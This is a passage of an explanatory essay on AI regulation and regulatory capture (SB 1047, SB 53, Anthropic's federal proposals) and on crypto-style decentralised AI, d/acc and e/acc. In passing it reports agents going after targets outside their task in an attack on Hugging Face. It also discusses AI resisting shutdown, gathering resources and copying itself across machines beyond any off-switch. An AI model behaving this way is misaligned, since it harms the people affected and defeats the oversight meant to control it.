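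Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), later used the model to explain its political programme. It wrote that advocacy groups contain idealists who think they are protecting the public and opportunists who know they are protecting market share. The programme has since grown to include election spending. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, argued in Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that the law should restrict harmful uses of AI and leave development alone. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it also has money at stake.

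### SB 1047

The most thorough test of the charge is SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Its backers included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk. The bill, which set no content limits, dealt with "critical harms" such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyber-attack on infrastructure.

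The final version of the bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. An earlier version also covered any model that performed about as well as one of that size. This alarmed small developers, because cheap models tend to match expensive ones within a year or two.

A rough calculation shows how high the final threshold was. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of the time, could do about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour during a large training run, and renting one cost perhaps $2 an hour:

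10²⁶ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million

Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest well-known open-weight model of summer 2024. At the same price, that training would cost a little over $50 million, well below the threshold. The cost condition also gave smaller companies some protection if computing became cheaper. At half the price, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, and the model would fall outside the law.

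The developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety protocol before training, protect the weights from theft, and take reasonable care that the model did not cause or materially enable a critical harm. From 2026 it would also have needed an outside audit every year. Two further duties drew most of the objections from open developers.

The first was the duty to be able to shut a model down completely, which members of the r/LocalLLaMA forum thought unworkable for a model that anyone can copy. Wiener accepted the objection, and by early summer he had amended the bill so the duty covered only models and copies under the developer's control. Opponents kept describing this "kill switch" requirement as a ban on open models for months afterwards.

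The second objection was harder to fix because it concerned models that other people had altered. A developer had to take reasonable care over both its original model and modified versions of it. Responsibility passed to the person who modified the model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. People usually quoted the $10 million, but at the prices above, that many operations would have cost about $42 million. Meta could therefore have remained partly responsible for a stranger's modifications even if they cost tens of millions of dollars, and removing a model's refusals costs far less.

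Open developers concluded that no company could responsibly release the weights of a covered model under such a law. This may be too pessimistic, because "reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard that does not demand a guarantee, and the final bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. That exclusion is close to the idea of marginal risk that open-source researchers had themselves proposed. But no court had applied the standard to a downloadable model, and a company's lawyers might well have advised it to keep the weights private rather than become the first case. Jeremy Howard suggested that the bill should regulate deployment instead, which was consistent with his argument the previous year.

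### The amendments and the veto

Anthropic also disliked the bill at first. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill only if legislators changed it to punish companies for actual catastrophes rather than enforce detailed rules beforehand. The legislature adopted several of Anthropic's suggestions in August. Under the amended bill, the state's attorney general could no longer sue a company for careless practices before any harm had occurred, though he could still ask a court to stop an imminent danger. The legislature also dropped a proposed new agency and the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

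OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the amendments. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and several Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna, campaigned hard against it. Its supporters included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union, more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies, and Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI and described the decision as a tough call.

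Each side accused the other of having a financial interest in the bill. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety testing and might have gained customers from a law requiring audits. After critics pointed this out, he gave up his shares and challenged the investors opposing the bill to give up theirs. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would harm universities and open-source developers. She also had a financial interest, because Andreessen's firm had invested in her start-up, though her warning could still be right.

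Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that singling out the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered where people use a model. Yandle's observation about regulators helps explain why the bill selected models by size and cost, since nobody knows how to measure a model's danger as simply as counting operations and dollars.

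### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
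|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Smaller companies | Outside the law if their models cost less | Lighter duties if annual revenue is $500 million or less |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish safety plans and test results |
| Copies modified by others | Original developer partly responsible | No duty to prevent misuse |
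| Shutdown | Required for copies under the developer's control | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

SB 53 removed the open developers' two main objections, since a company can publish a safety plan and then release the weights. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had urged him to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, but it spoke favourably of the final law, and Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged the bill's allowances for start-ups but objected that the state was still regulating how companies develop AI. The firm kept objecting even after most of the changes that open developers had wanted were made, which suggests that it was defending a wider principle or interest than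 the freedom to publish weights.

### Testing the charge

Most large companies lobbied against SB 1047, whereas they would presumably have lobbied for it if they were using safety law to shut out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta, the kind of companies Andreessen had accused of wanting a cartel, opposed the bill alongside him. Anthropic was the main exception among the leading developers, but it gave only hesitant approval after asking legislators to weaken the bill.

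A defender of the capture theory could answer that OpenAI opposed California's rules only to get federal ones. This answer has some merit, because a national licence would be a more valuable barrier to competitors than a state law, and Altman had asked for something like it. But if supporting a bill and opposing it both prove capture, no position a company takes on a bill could count against the charge.

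The theory also predicts that smaller firms will pay more in proportion to their size, because some costs of compliance are fixed. A hypothetical $1 million safety audit would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million model but only 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion one. SB 1047 avoided much of this disparity by exempting anyone who spent less than $100 million, and its largest fines rose with the amount spent on computing. Almost all the start-ups that Y Combinator represents would have paid nothing directly.

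Small companies might still have paid indirectly. Thousands of them build products on models they could never afford to train, and if the law had persuaded Meta to stop releasing its largest models, they would have had to rent access from a closed competitor such as OpenAI. I think this cost was the open developers' best argument, and it holds even if legislators were sincere and would have strengthened closed companies only by accident.

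Captured rules also tend to exempt the firms that wrote them, for example by excusing products already on the market. Neither California bill did this. Both put the heaviest duties on the richest developers and the lightest on everyone else, which counts against the idea that they protect the richest. SB 53 fits the theory a little better in another respect. The leading companies already published safety plans of the kind it requires, so the law added little to their work while requiring any later rival of the same size to publish a plan too. Still, a rival that large would have revenue of more than $500 million and could afford to write one.

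### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a technology investor then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about why AI both excited and frightened him. Sacks also said that Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

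Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He pointed out that SB 53 spared smaller companies and said that he would prefer a single federal standard. Sacks had exaggerated Anthropic's influence, given that the company had joined the campaign for SB 1047 late and without enthusiasm. Anthropic's lobbying record does not reveal whether fear or profit moved its executives, since a company could have endorsed SB 53 either because it sincerely feared AI or because it wanted to look responsible to customers.

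A year later Sacks made a more precise complaint. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that this threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. The threshold is a tenth of the one in both California bills, and Meta had already passed it with Llama 3.1 in 2024. Sacks was right that a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper.

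Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) added in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. He preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, and thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

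This is better evidence of capture than anything in the history of SB 1047, but the capture is of a different kind from the one Andreessen described. A company that writes lenient rules for itself protects itself from the regulator, and its smaller competitors may benefit too. Anthropic also had reason to fear the regulator, because the government had forced it to withdraw models earlier that year. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws.

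### Amodei's case for slowing down

By then Amodei had publicly asked for much more. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and he feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He thought a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

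Amodei said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He said researchers were learning a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for advocating rules, but he did not think this was a reason to stop.

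One part of the plan looks much like what Andreessen had predicted. Amodei wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, and he asked for protection from antitrust law so that they could. Parekh (2026) remarked in a newsletter that antitrust law exists to punish competitors who coordinate in this way. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI welcomed the essay. A joint slowdown could prevent a disaster and still suit the companies taking part very well, so an outsider would want someone else to set its terms. Karpf (2026) raised the question of who should set them in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

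The industry was not unanimous, however, and large companies evidently want different things from the law depending on what they sell. Days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a conference that "we don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains a large model, so a slowdown could cost it sales.

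On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarised them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
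- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast the abilities of AI advanced across the industry.

Amodei argued that voluntary restraint was not enough, because one reckless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. He did not think lawsuits were enough either, though he wanted companies to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. He rejected a complete halt because he believed that AI would bring great benefits, that it could be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. To keep China from catching up, he proposed tighter controls on chips and distillation. *On Dario’s Second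 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly be a minimum standard that states could exceed, which clearly differed from the leaked draft.

Anthropic took some of these steps without waiting for Congress. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. These measures cost money, which makes pure self-interest a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because the company had just sold shares to the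 public and needed to look trustworthy.

The 14 days impressed few people. According to Parekh, the law Amodei wants would impose 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and judged that Anthropic was offering to slow to 85.

### Reason's reply

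Tosin Akintola responded in the libertarian magazine Reason on the day the second essay was published. He called the framework "anticompetitive" and objected that it would make the government the final judge of which models reach the market. Amodei had not defined an "unacceptable risk". He asked for a proper administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, but Akintola thought he had forgotten that the Trump administration had already made such decisions against Anthropic.

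This argument about government power is stronger than the one about competition. Parekh reports that the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, as they were under SB 1047. The waiting period might even help companies in second place, since it would restrict the most capable models first. But a developer of open-weight models would come under the law just as the developer became a serious competitor to Anthropic. Officials could take a risk in approving a closed model, because they could withdraw permission at any time. They would have good reason to refuse an open release, even without any wish to favour closed companies, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

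Akintola also doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an earlier article in Reason pointed out that those supervisors are federal employees and said it was hard to imagine them staying neutral in the current political climate. Private evaluators face a different problem, because the company they assess can withhold evidence from the public. In early November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has close ties to Anthropic, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR noted that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. Amodei could say that this is why the law should guarantee evaluators access, but access alone would not let the public read what they found.

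## Crypto communities and the case for decentralised control

Many people who build cryptocurrency systems share Akintola's objection to a government deciding which powerful models reach the market, and Andreessen's objection to a few companies deciding it. They want AI to run without any single controller. Two earlier disputes, one about encryption and one about money, shaped this view.

### The fight over exporting encryption

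In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover books, and anyone overseas with a scanner could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

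Software companies usually complied by selling a weaker version abroad. Netscape's export browser used 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days by trying possible keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The 128-bit keys in the American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many values, so the same machines would have needed far longer than the age of the universe to try them all.

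The Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held a copy of every key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part that let the police listen. The government dropped most of the export controls in 2000, after federal courts had begun to treat code as speech. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys made for export, which attackers could use to read supposedly secure traffic.

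Crypto builders cite the 1990s disputes over encryption controls whenever someone proposes to control model weights or chips. The comparison is good on enforcement, since people can copy weights as easily as PGP. It is weaker on danger, because encryption mostly protects the person using it, while a model that finds security flaws can help an attacker as readily as a defender. People also worry that an AI model might pursue goals of its own, which nobody in the 1990s feared an encryption program would do.

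Bitcoin, which began in 2009, applied the same distrust to banks. Instead of relying on a bank's promise to honour their payments, Bitcoin users rely on thousands of independent computers that check every payment against the same published rules. People in crypto call such a set of rules a protocol.

### Private inference and Venice

Inference, which means running a trained model to get an answer, is the easiest part of AI to do without relying on a company, and hobbyists do it at home. Erik Voorhees, who had earlier founded the crypto exchange ShapeShift, launched the AI service Venice in 2024 for people who want similar privacy without the hardware. He presented it as a matter of principle, saying he wants to keep the state out of people's conversations with AI, just as Bitcoin's supporters want to separate money from the state.

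In Venice's original design, the user's browser stored the conversation history, and Venice's server passed each request to a rented machine without the user's name. The company acknowledged that the machine had to read the request in plain text. This may well have been better than an ordinary chatbot service, but customers still had to trust Venice and the machine's owner not to keep a copy, because nothing in the design prevented it.

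A stronger method uses chips with a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The chip issues a signed statement of which program is running there, but users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would remove that need, but it is still far too slow for large models.

Venice also markets its service as one that doesn't refuse requests, and it worked with Hartford's Dolphin project on an uncensored model. Its advertising tends to conflate this with privacy, but the two are separate. A completely private service could still refuse to write malware. Someone may accept the case for private conversations without agreeing that a hosted model should answer every request.

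### Training over the internet

Training is much harder to decentralise than inference. It usually takes place in one large data centre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips there have to update one another several times a second. An internet connection is too slow for that.

Suppose a model with 10 billion weights is trained on machines linked by 100-megabit connections. The weights take up about 20 gigabytes, so sending them takes 27 minutes. If each training step takes ten seconds and the machines exchange all their weights after every step, they will spend more than 99% of their time waiting. The usual solution is for each machine to train its own copy of the model for many steps before sending its changes to be averaged with the others'. With 500 steps between exchanges, waiting falls to about a quarter of the time, and to 7% if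 the machines also compress what they send to a quarter of its size. Recent research has found that, surprisingly, the averaged model still learns nearly as well.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that distributed training methods often reduce communication between machines by a factor of about 500. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 across several continents, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Hugging Face distinguishes three approaches, which developers can combine: Prime Intellect gives each site a full copy of the model, Pluralis Research splits one model between sites, and Nous Research concentrates on compression. Splitting the model matters for hobbyists because a home computer cannot hold a full copy of a large model.

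In Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms*, the company claims that no core technical obstacle remains. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and the cost of computing is an obstacle even if the method works. A common estimate of the work needed to train a model is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion weights and used about a trillion tokens:

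6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

The threshold in California's SB 1047 was 10²⁶ operations, more than 1,600 times as many. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the leading start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025. At 2024 prices, that would have paid for roughly one training run at the California threshold.

In theory, volunteers could supply the machines for free. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on people's home computers, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and was the first network to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take more than three years, even if none were wasted. Kryś and colleagues warn that training a model is very different from simulating proteins, so training would probably take longer.

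Large companies can use the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to stay ahead because they can quickly adopt any method that helps their smaller rivals. Decentralised training might produce useful models, but by itself it is unlikely to end the advantage of whoever owns the most chips.

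### Nous Research and Prime Intellect on safety

Nous Research, whose co-founder Teknium was unimpressed by OpenAI's open-weight models, is best known for its Hermes models. Its 2024 technical report on Hermes 3 described a model that follows instructions closely without moral judgement, leaving limits to whoever builds a product with it. This is a more professional version of Hartford's "composable alignment". When Nous later published its own test of refusals, it treated a low rate as an achievement, but reversed the scoring for a few subjects where a good model should refuse, including harm to children and suicide. Nous evidently thinks some limits belong in the model, but disagrees with the large companies about how many.

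Prime Intellect talks less about refusals. It says it wants to keep artificial general intelligence open and out of the hands of a few companies. Vincent Weisser, one of its founders, is thanked for comments in the essay that introduced d/acc, discussed below. The company's methods have been more conventional than its aim. INTELLECT-2 started from an Alibaba model, and INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, started from a Z.ai model and was trained further on 512 chips in a single cluster. That was a sensible way to make a better model, but it leaves Prime Intellect dependent on large companies continuing to publish weights.

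Nous and Prime Intellect, like Venice and the crypto exchange Coinbase, signed Microsoft's July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". In their own material, the two companies write mainly about who should have power over a model. That is a serious safety question, but collective ownership by its users would not make a deceptive model any more honest.

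Shared ownership also tends to give wealthy people more votes, a problem that crypto communities know well. Projects usually plan to give tokens to people who contribute computing power. These tokens can carry a share of the income or a vote, but people can also buy them. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, once measured its members' opinions with a tool called Carbonvote, which weighted votes by the number of coins each voter held. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin later acknowledged that a few wealthy holders had dominated the results.

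### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin is also the most prominent person in crypto to take the danger of AI seriously. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) answered a manifesto by Andreessen. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it by even ten years can do great harm. But he thought AI was different from the printing press or the aeroplane, because it might become a new kind of mind that surpasses our own. He argued that almost any goal gives a superintelligent system a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and that people could get in the way of both. He called this speculative, but noted that the argument had survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

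Buterin was equally afraid of the people who might control such a system. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he worried that a political elite of 500 could use the same technology to rule a country. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, and a robot army would remove that check. He complained of plans that involved "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His example of a well-meant structure that failed was OpenAI's board, which had just dismissed Sam Altman and then taken him back.

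Buterin's alternative was d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He argued that some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and that society should deliberately speed up the second kind. He compared this to geography. Switzerland can have a weak central government partly because its mountains make it hard to invade, while people on open plains have usually had to submit to someone strong enough to protect them. Buterin connects safety with liberty by arguing that people have less need for a powerful protector when defence is easy.

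The programme covers physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. Clean indoor air slows the spread of airborne diseases, natural or engineered, without anyone having to identify an attacker. Secure phones and browsers reduce the need to hunt down each hacker. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, displays a correction only when people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. Buterin acknowledged that the underlying principle came from effective altruism, where it is called differential technology development.

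Buterin also did not think that a large number of competing AIs would keep one another in check, as many in crypto hope. Markets left alone often produce monopolies. Ethereum had tried to prevent any one program from running most of its network, and the share of the most popular one, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but this took years of deliberate persuasion. If the leading AI could improve itself, it might pull ahead before a similar effort could work. He hoped people would instead build tools that work closely with human users, and eventually connect them directly to the brain. That last step is the most speculative part of his essay.

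### Liability and a pause button

AI safety researchers objected that better vaccines and browsers would take decades, while superintelligence might arrive in five years. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling criticism he had received and responded with two policies that many libertarians would not expect from a founder of Ethereum.

The first was legal liability, which he wanted to fall mainly on users, since they decide what an AI does, but also on companies that offer or develop models, because a user may be too poor to pay for a catastrophe. More unusually, he suggested making people liable if an AI takes over equipment they own or operate. This would give a laboratory or power company a strong reason to secure its systems in advance. He had disagreed with those who called SB 1047 a threat to open source, but thought its focus on training costs was already out of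 date, because DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about $6 million.

If liability was not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. A training run that normally takes 100 days would take almost three years with a tenth of the chips, and 27 years with a hundredth. Industrial AI chips would stop working without a weekly signature from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would authorise either every device or none, so a government could not exempt its own army. The requirement would not apply to consumer computers.

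Because all three bodies must sign to keep the system running, any one of them can stop it by refusing. Suppose, for illustration, that the bodies decide independently, and that each has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing to sign in a normal year and a 30% chance of wrongly signing in an emergency.

| Signatures needed | Chance of stopping by mistake | Chance of running on in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
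| All three | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Any two | 0.1% | 21.6% |
| Any one | Under 0.001% | 65.7% |

Someone whose greatest fear is superintelligence will prefer the first row. But that option also lets one body force concessions from the whole industry, which is odd for a scheme meant to prevent anyone from having too much power. In practice, the bodies would not decide independently, since the same governments would pressure all of them.

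The pause also conflicts with the rest of the crypto programme. It depends on the most dangerous training taking place on industrial chips, while decentralised training aims to make consumer machines sufficient. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) states openly that its method attacks the concentration of computing on which such controls rely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments could lose the ability to detect large training runs within a decade if distributed methods continue to scale, though it is unclear whether those methods can keep up with the frontier. Buterin accepted that any pause would be temporary, guessing that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

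### Buterin's quarrel with Plan C

By 2026 Buterin was trying to put more of these ideas into practice. In February, according to ForkLog, he said Ethereum could return to its best ideas of 2014 with the help of AI and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. In a March talk he criticised Silicon Valley's vision of AI, in which identical, enormous data centres automate everything as fast as possible (Buterin, 2026, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*).

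In his latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November, Buterin (2026) disagrees with Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among AI safety researchers and one of Buterin's heroes since his teens. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and tell the public why. Alexander opposes it as a strategy and wants to leave room for what he calls Plan C. In this plan, the companies that care about alignment get as far ahead as they can, stop just before AI becomes truly dangerous, use their lead to make it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

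Buterin objects that people should act in ways that would still be good if everyone acted that way, a principle he says he learned from Alexander. If several companies in different countries each believe they are the careful one and follow Plan C, they create the race that the plan was supposed to help the careful company win. He thinks the plan is in practice the same as crude nationalism about AI, despite its much gentler tone. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also doubts that a leader could stay in control under such pressure, and notes that the big laboratories' plans for sharing the proceeds mostly concern their own countries.

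Alexander reasonably replies that the companies are already racing and somebody careful might as well be in front. He would also prefer a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, which criticises him for other reasons. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his view. He sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, but one of his proposals is a "transparent sandbox" that would store the parts of a model's weights in different countries, so that no organisation held them all. This would decentralise control over a model without letting everyone download it, and safety researchers may find it easier to accept than open release.

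### What decentralisation leaves unsolved

Decentralisation does deal with abuse by whoever controls a model, which is much of what hobbyists on r/LocalLLaMA want from it. In 2024, as CryptoSlate reported, Buterin called open models on consumer hardware a hedge against a future in which a few servers mediate most human thought, while supporting stricter rules for large models. Such a hedge is useful even if most people keep using ChatGPT.

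Decentralised control does nothing by itself about misuse, and a recent case is uncomfortable for people who build on cryptography. In early December 2026 the American government and several large companies urged a rapid move to newer encryption, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argued that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. The companies withheld their methods, and a network of anonymous volunteers could hardly have done the same. But everyone else now has to trust two companies and a government about which cryptography is still secure.

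Loss of control is an even harder problem. Kryś and colleagues explain that even an open-weight model usually needs a data centre to run at scale, and the authorities can intervene there. A network of home computers that coordinate directly and replace any machine that fails would have no such point of intervention. No training network was fully decentralised when the paper was written in 2025, but several developers were aiming for it. Kryś and colleagues report that people in the field recognise the "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

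Ethereum's history suggests that a decentralised community can sometimes stop something harmful. In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the network, and took about $50 million. Ethereum's developers and users argued for a month, then changed the network's records to return the money. A minority refused and kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic. The reversal worked because the program happened to lock the stolen coins for several weeks. An AI copying itself between machines would keep spreading during a month of argument, and it would still be running if even a minority declined to switch it off.

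### FTX and safety funding

Crypto money has also funded a good deal of AI safety research. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. The exchange FTX was briefly another large source. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism, and the FTX Future Fund, launched in February 2022, had promised about $160 million in grants by that September, including some for AI safety. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic.

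FTX went bankrupt that November, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. The fund's staff resigned, and researchers lost grants they had been counting on. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Anthropic shares had risen sharply in value, and the bankruptcy administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

Critics of AI safety had several reasons to remember FTX's collapse. FTX had promised to look after other people's money, the kind of promise Bitcoin was meant to make unnecessary. Bankman-Fried had also lobbied for crypto regulation that many builders thought would favour large exchanges like his. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, he defended his proposals in a podcast debate against Voorhees, who went on to found Venice. Bankman-Fried had funded research into AI risk too, so people who saw him exposed as a fraud might reasonably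 be suspicious of other wealthy executives who fund such research and ask for rules on their own industry.

It is much harder to show that the collapse changed many minds. Surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, found that effective altruists were somewhat less satisfied with the movement afterwards, and that most Americans had never heard of it. Neither result concerns open-source developers or crypto builders. A commentator for the crypto publication Unchained wrote that AI accelerationists and people worried about AI shared flaws that "ultimately sum out to authoritarianism", but a single column does not show that this view was widespread.

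Buterin's online polls come a little closer to the right audience. A year after FTX collapsed, he asked people whether they would rather see one organisation monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. The proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. The majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them. The samples were small and drawn from Buterin's followers. Without similar polls from before November 2022, they cannot show whether FTX affected the answers. The preference may be older, since the cypherpunks would probably have voted the same way in 1992.

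## Effective accelerationism and the separation into camps

People who disliked chatbot refusals, licensing proposals or Sam Bankman-Fried had little to do with one another at first. Starting in 2022, some of them gathered around effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which gave them a label and a common opponent. By 2024, people on both sides often wrote as if everyone with an opinion about AI were either a "doomer" or an "accelerationist".

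### How e/acc began

The founders of effective accelerationism got to know one another early in the Covid pandemic, in late-night voice conversations on Twitter. In *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in the winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova describes them as frustrated engineers, many at large technology companies, who used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. One of them, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement in May 2022 in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. The movement's name mocks effective altruism. Few outsiders noticed it until the end of that year.

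Jezos complained about the big technology companies at least as much as about AI safety. He thought they rewarded status-seekers over builders, and that public hostility to technology had made engineers ashamed of their work. He wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". He quit his job, moved back in with his parents and took out a loan to start a company, spending $100,000 on graphics chips that he ran at home.

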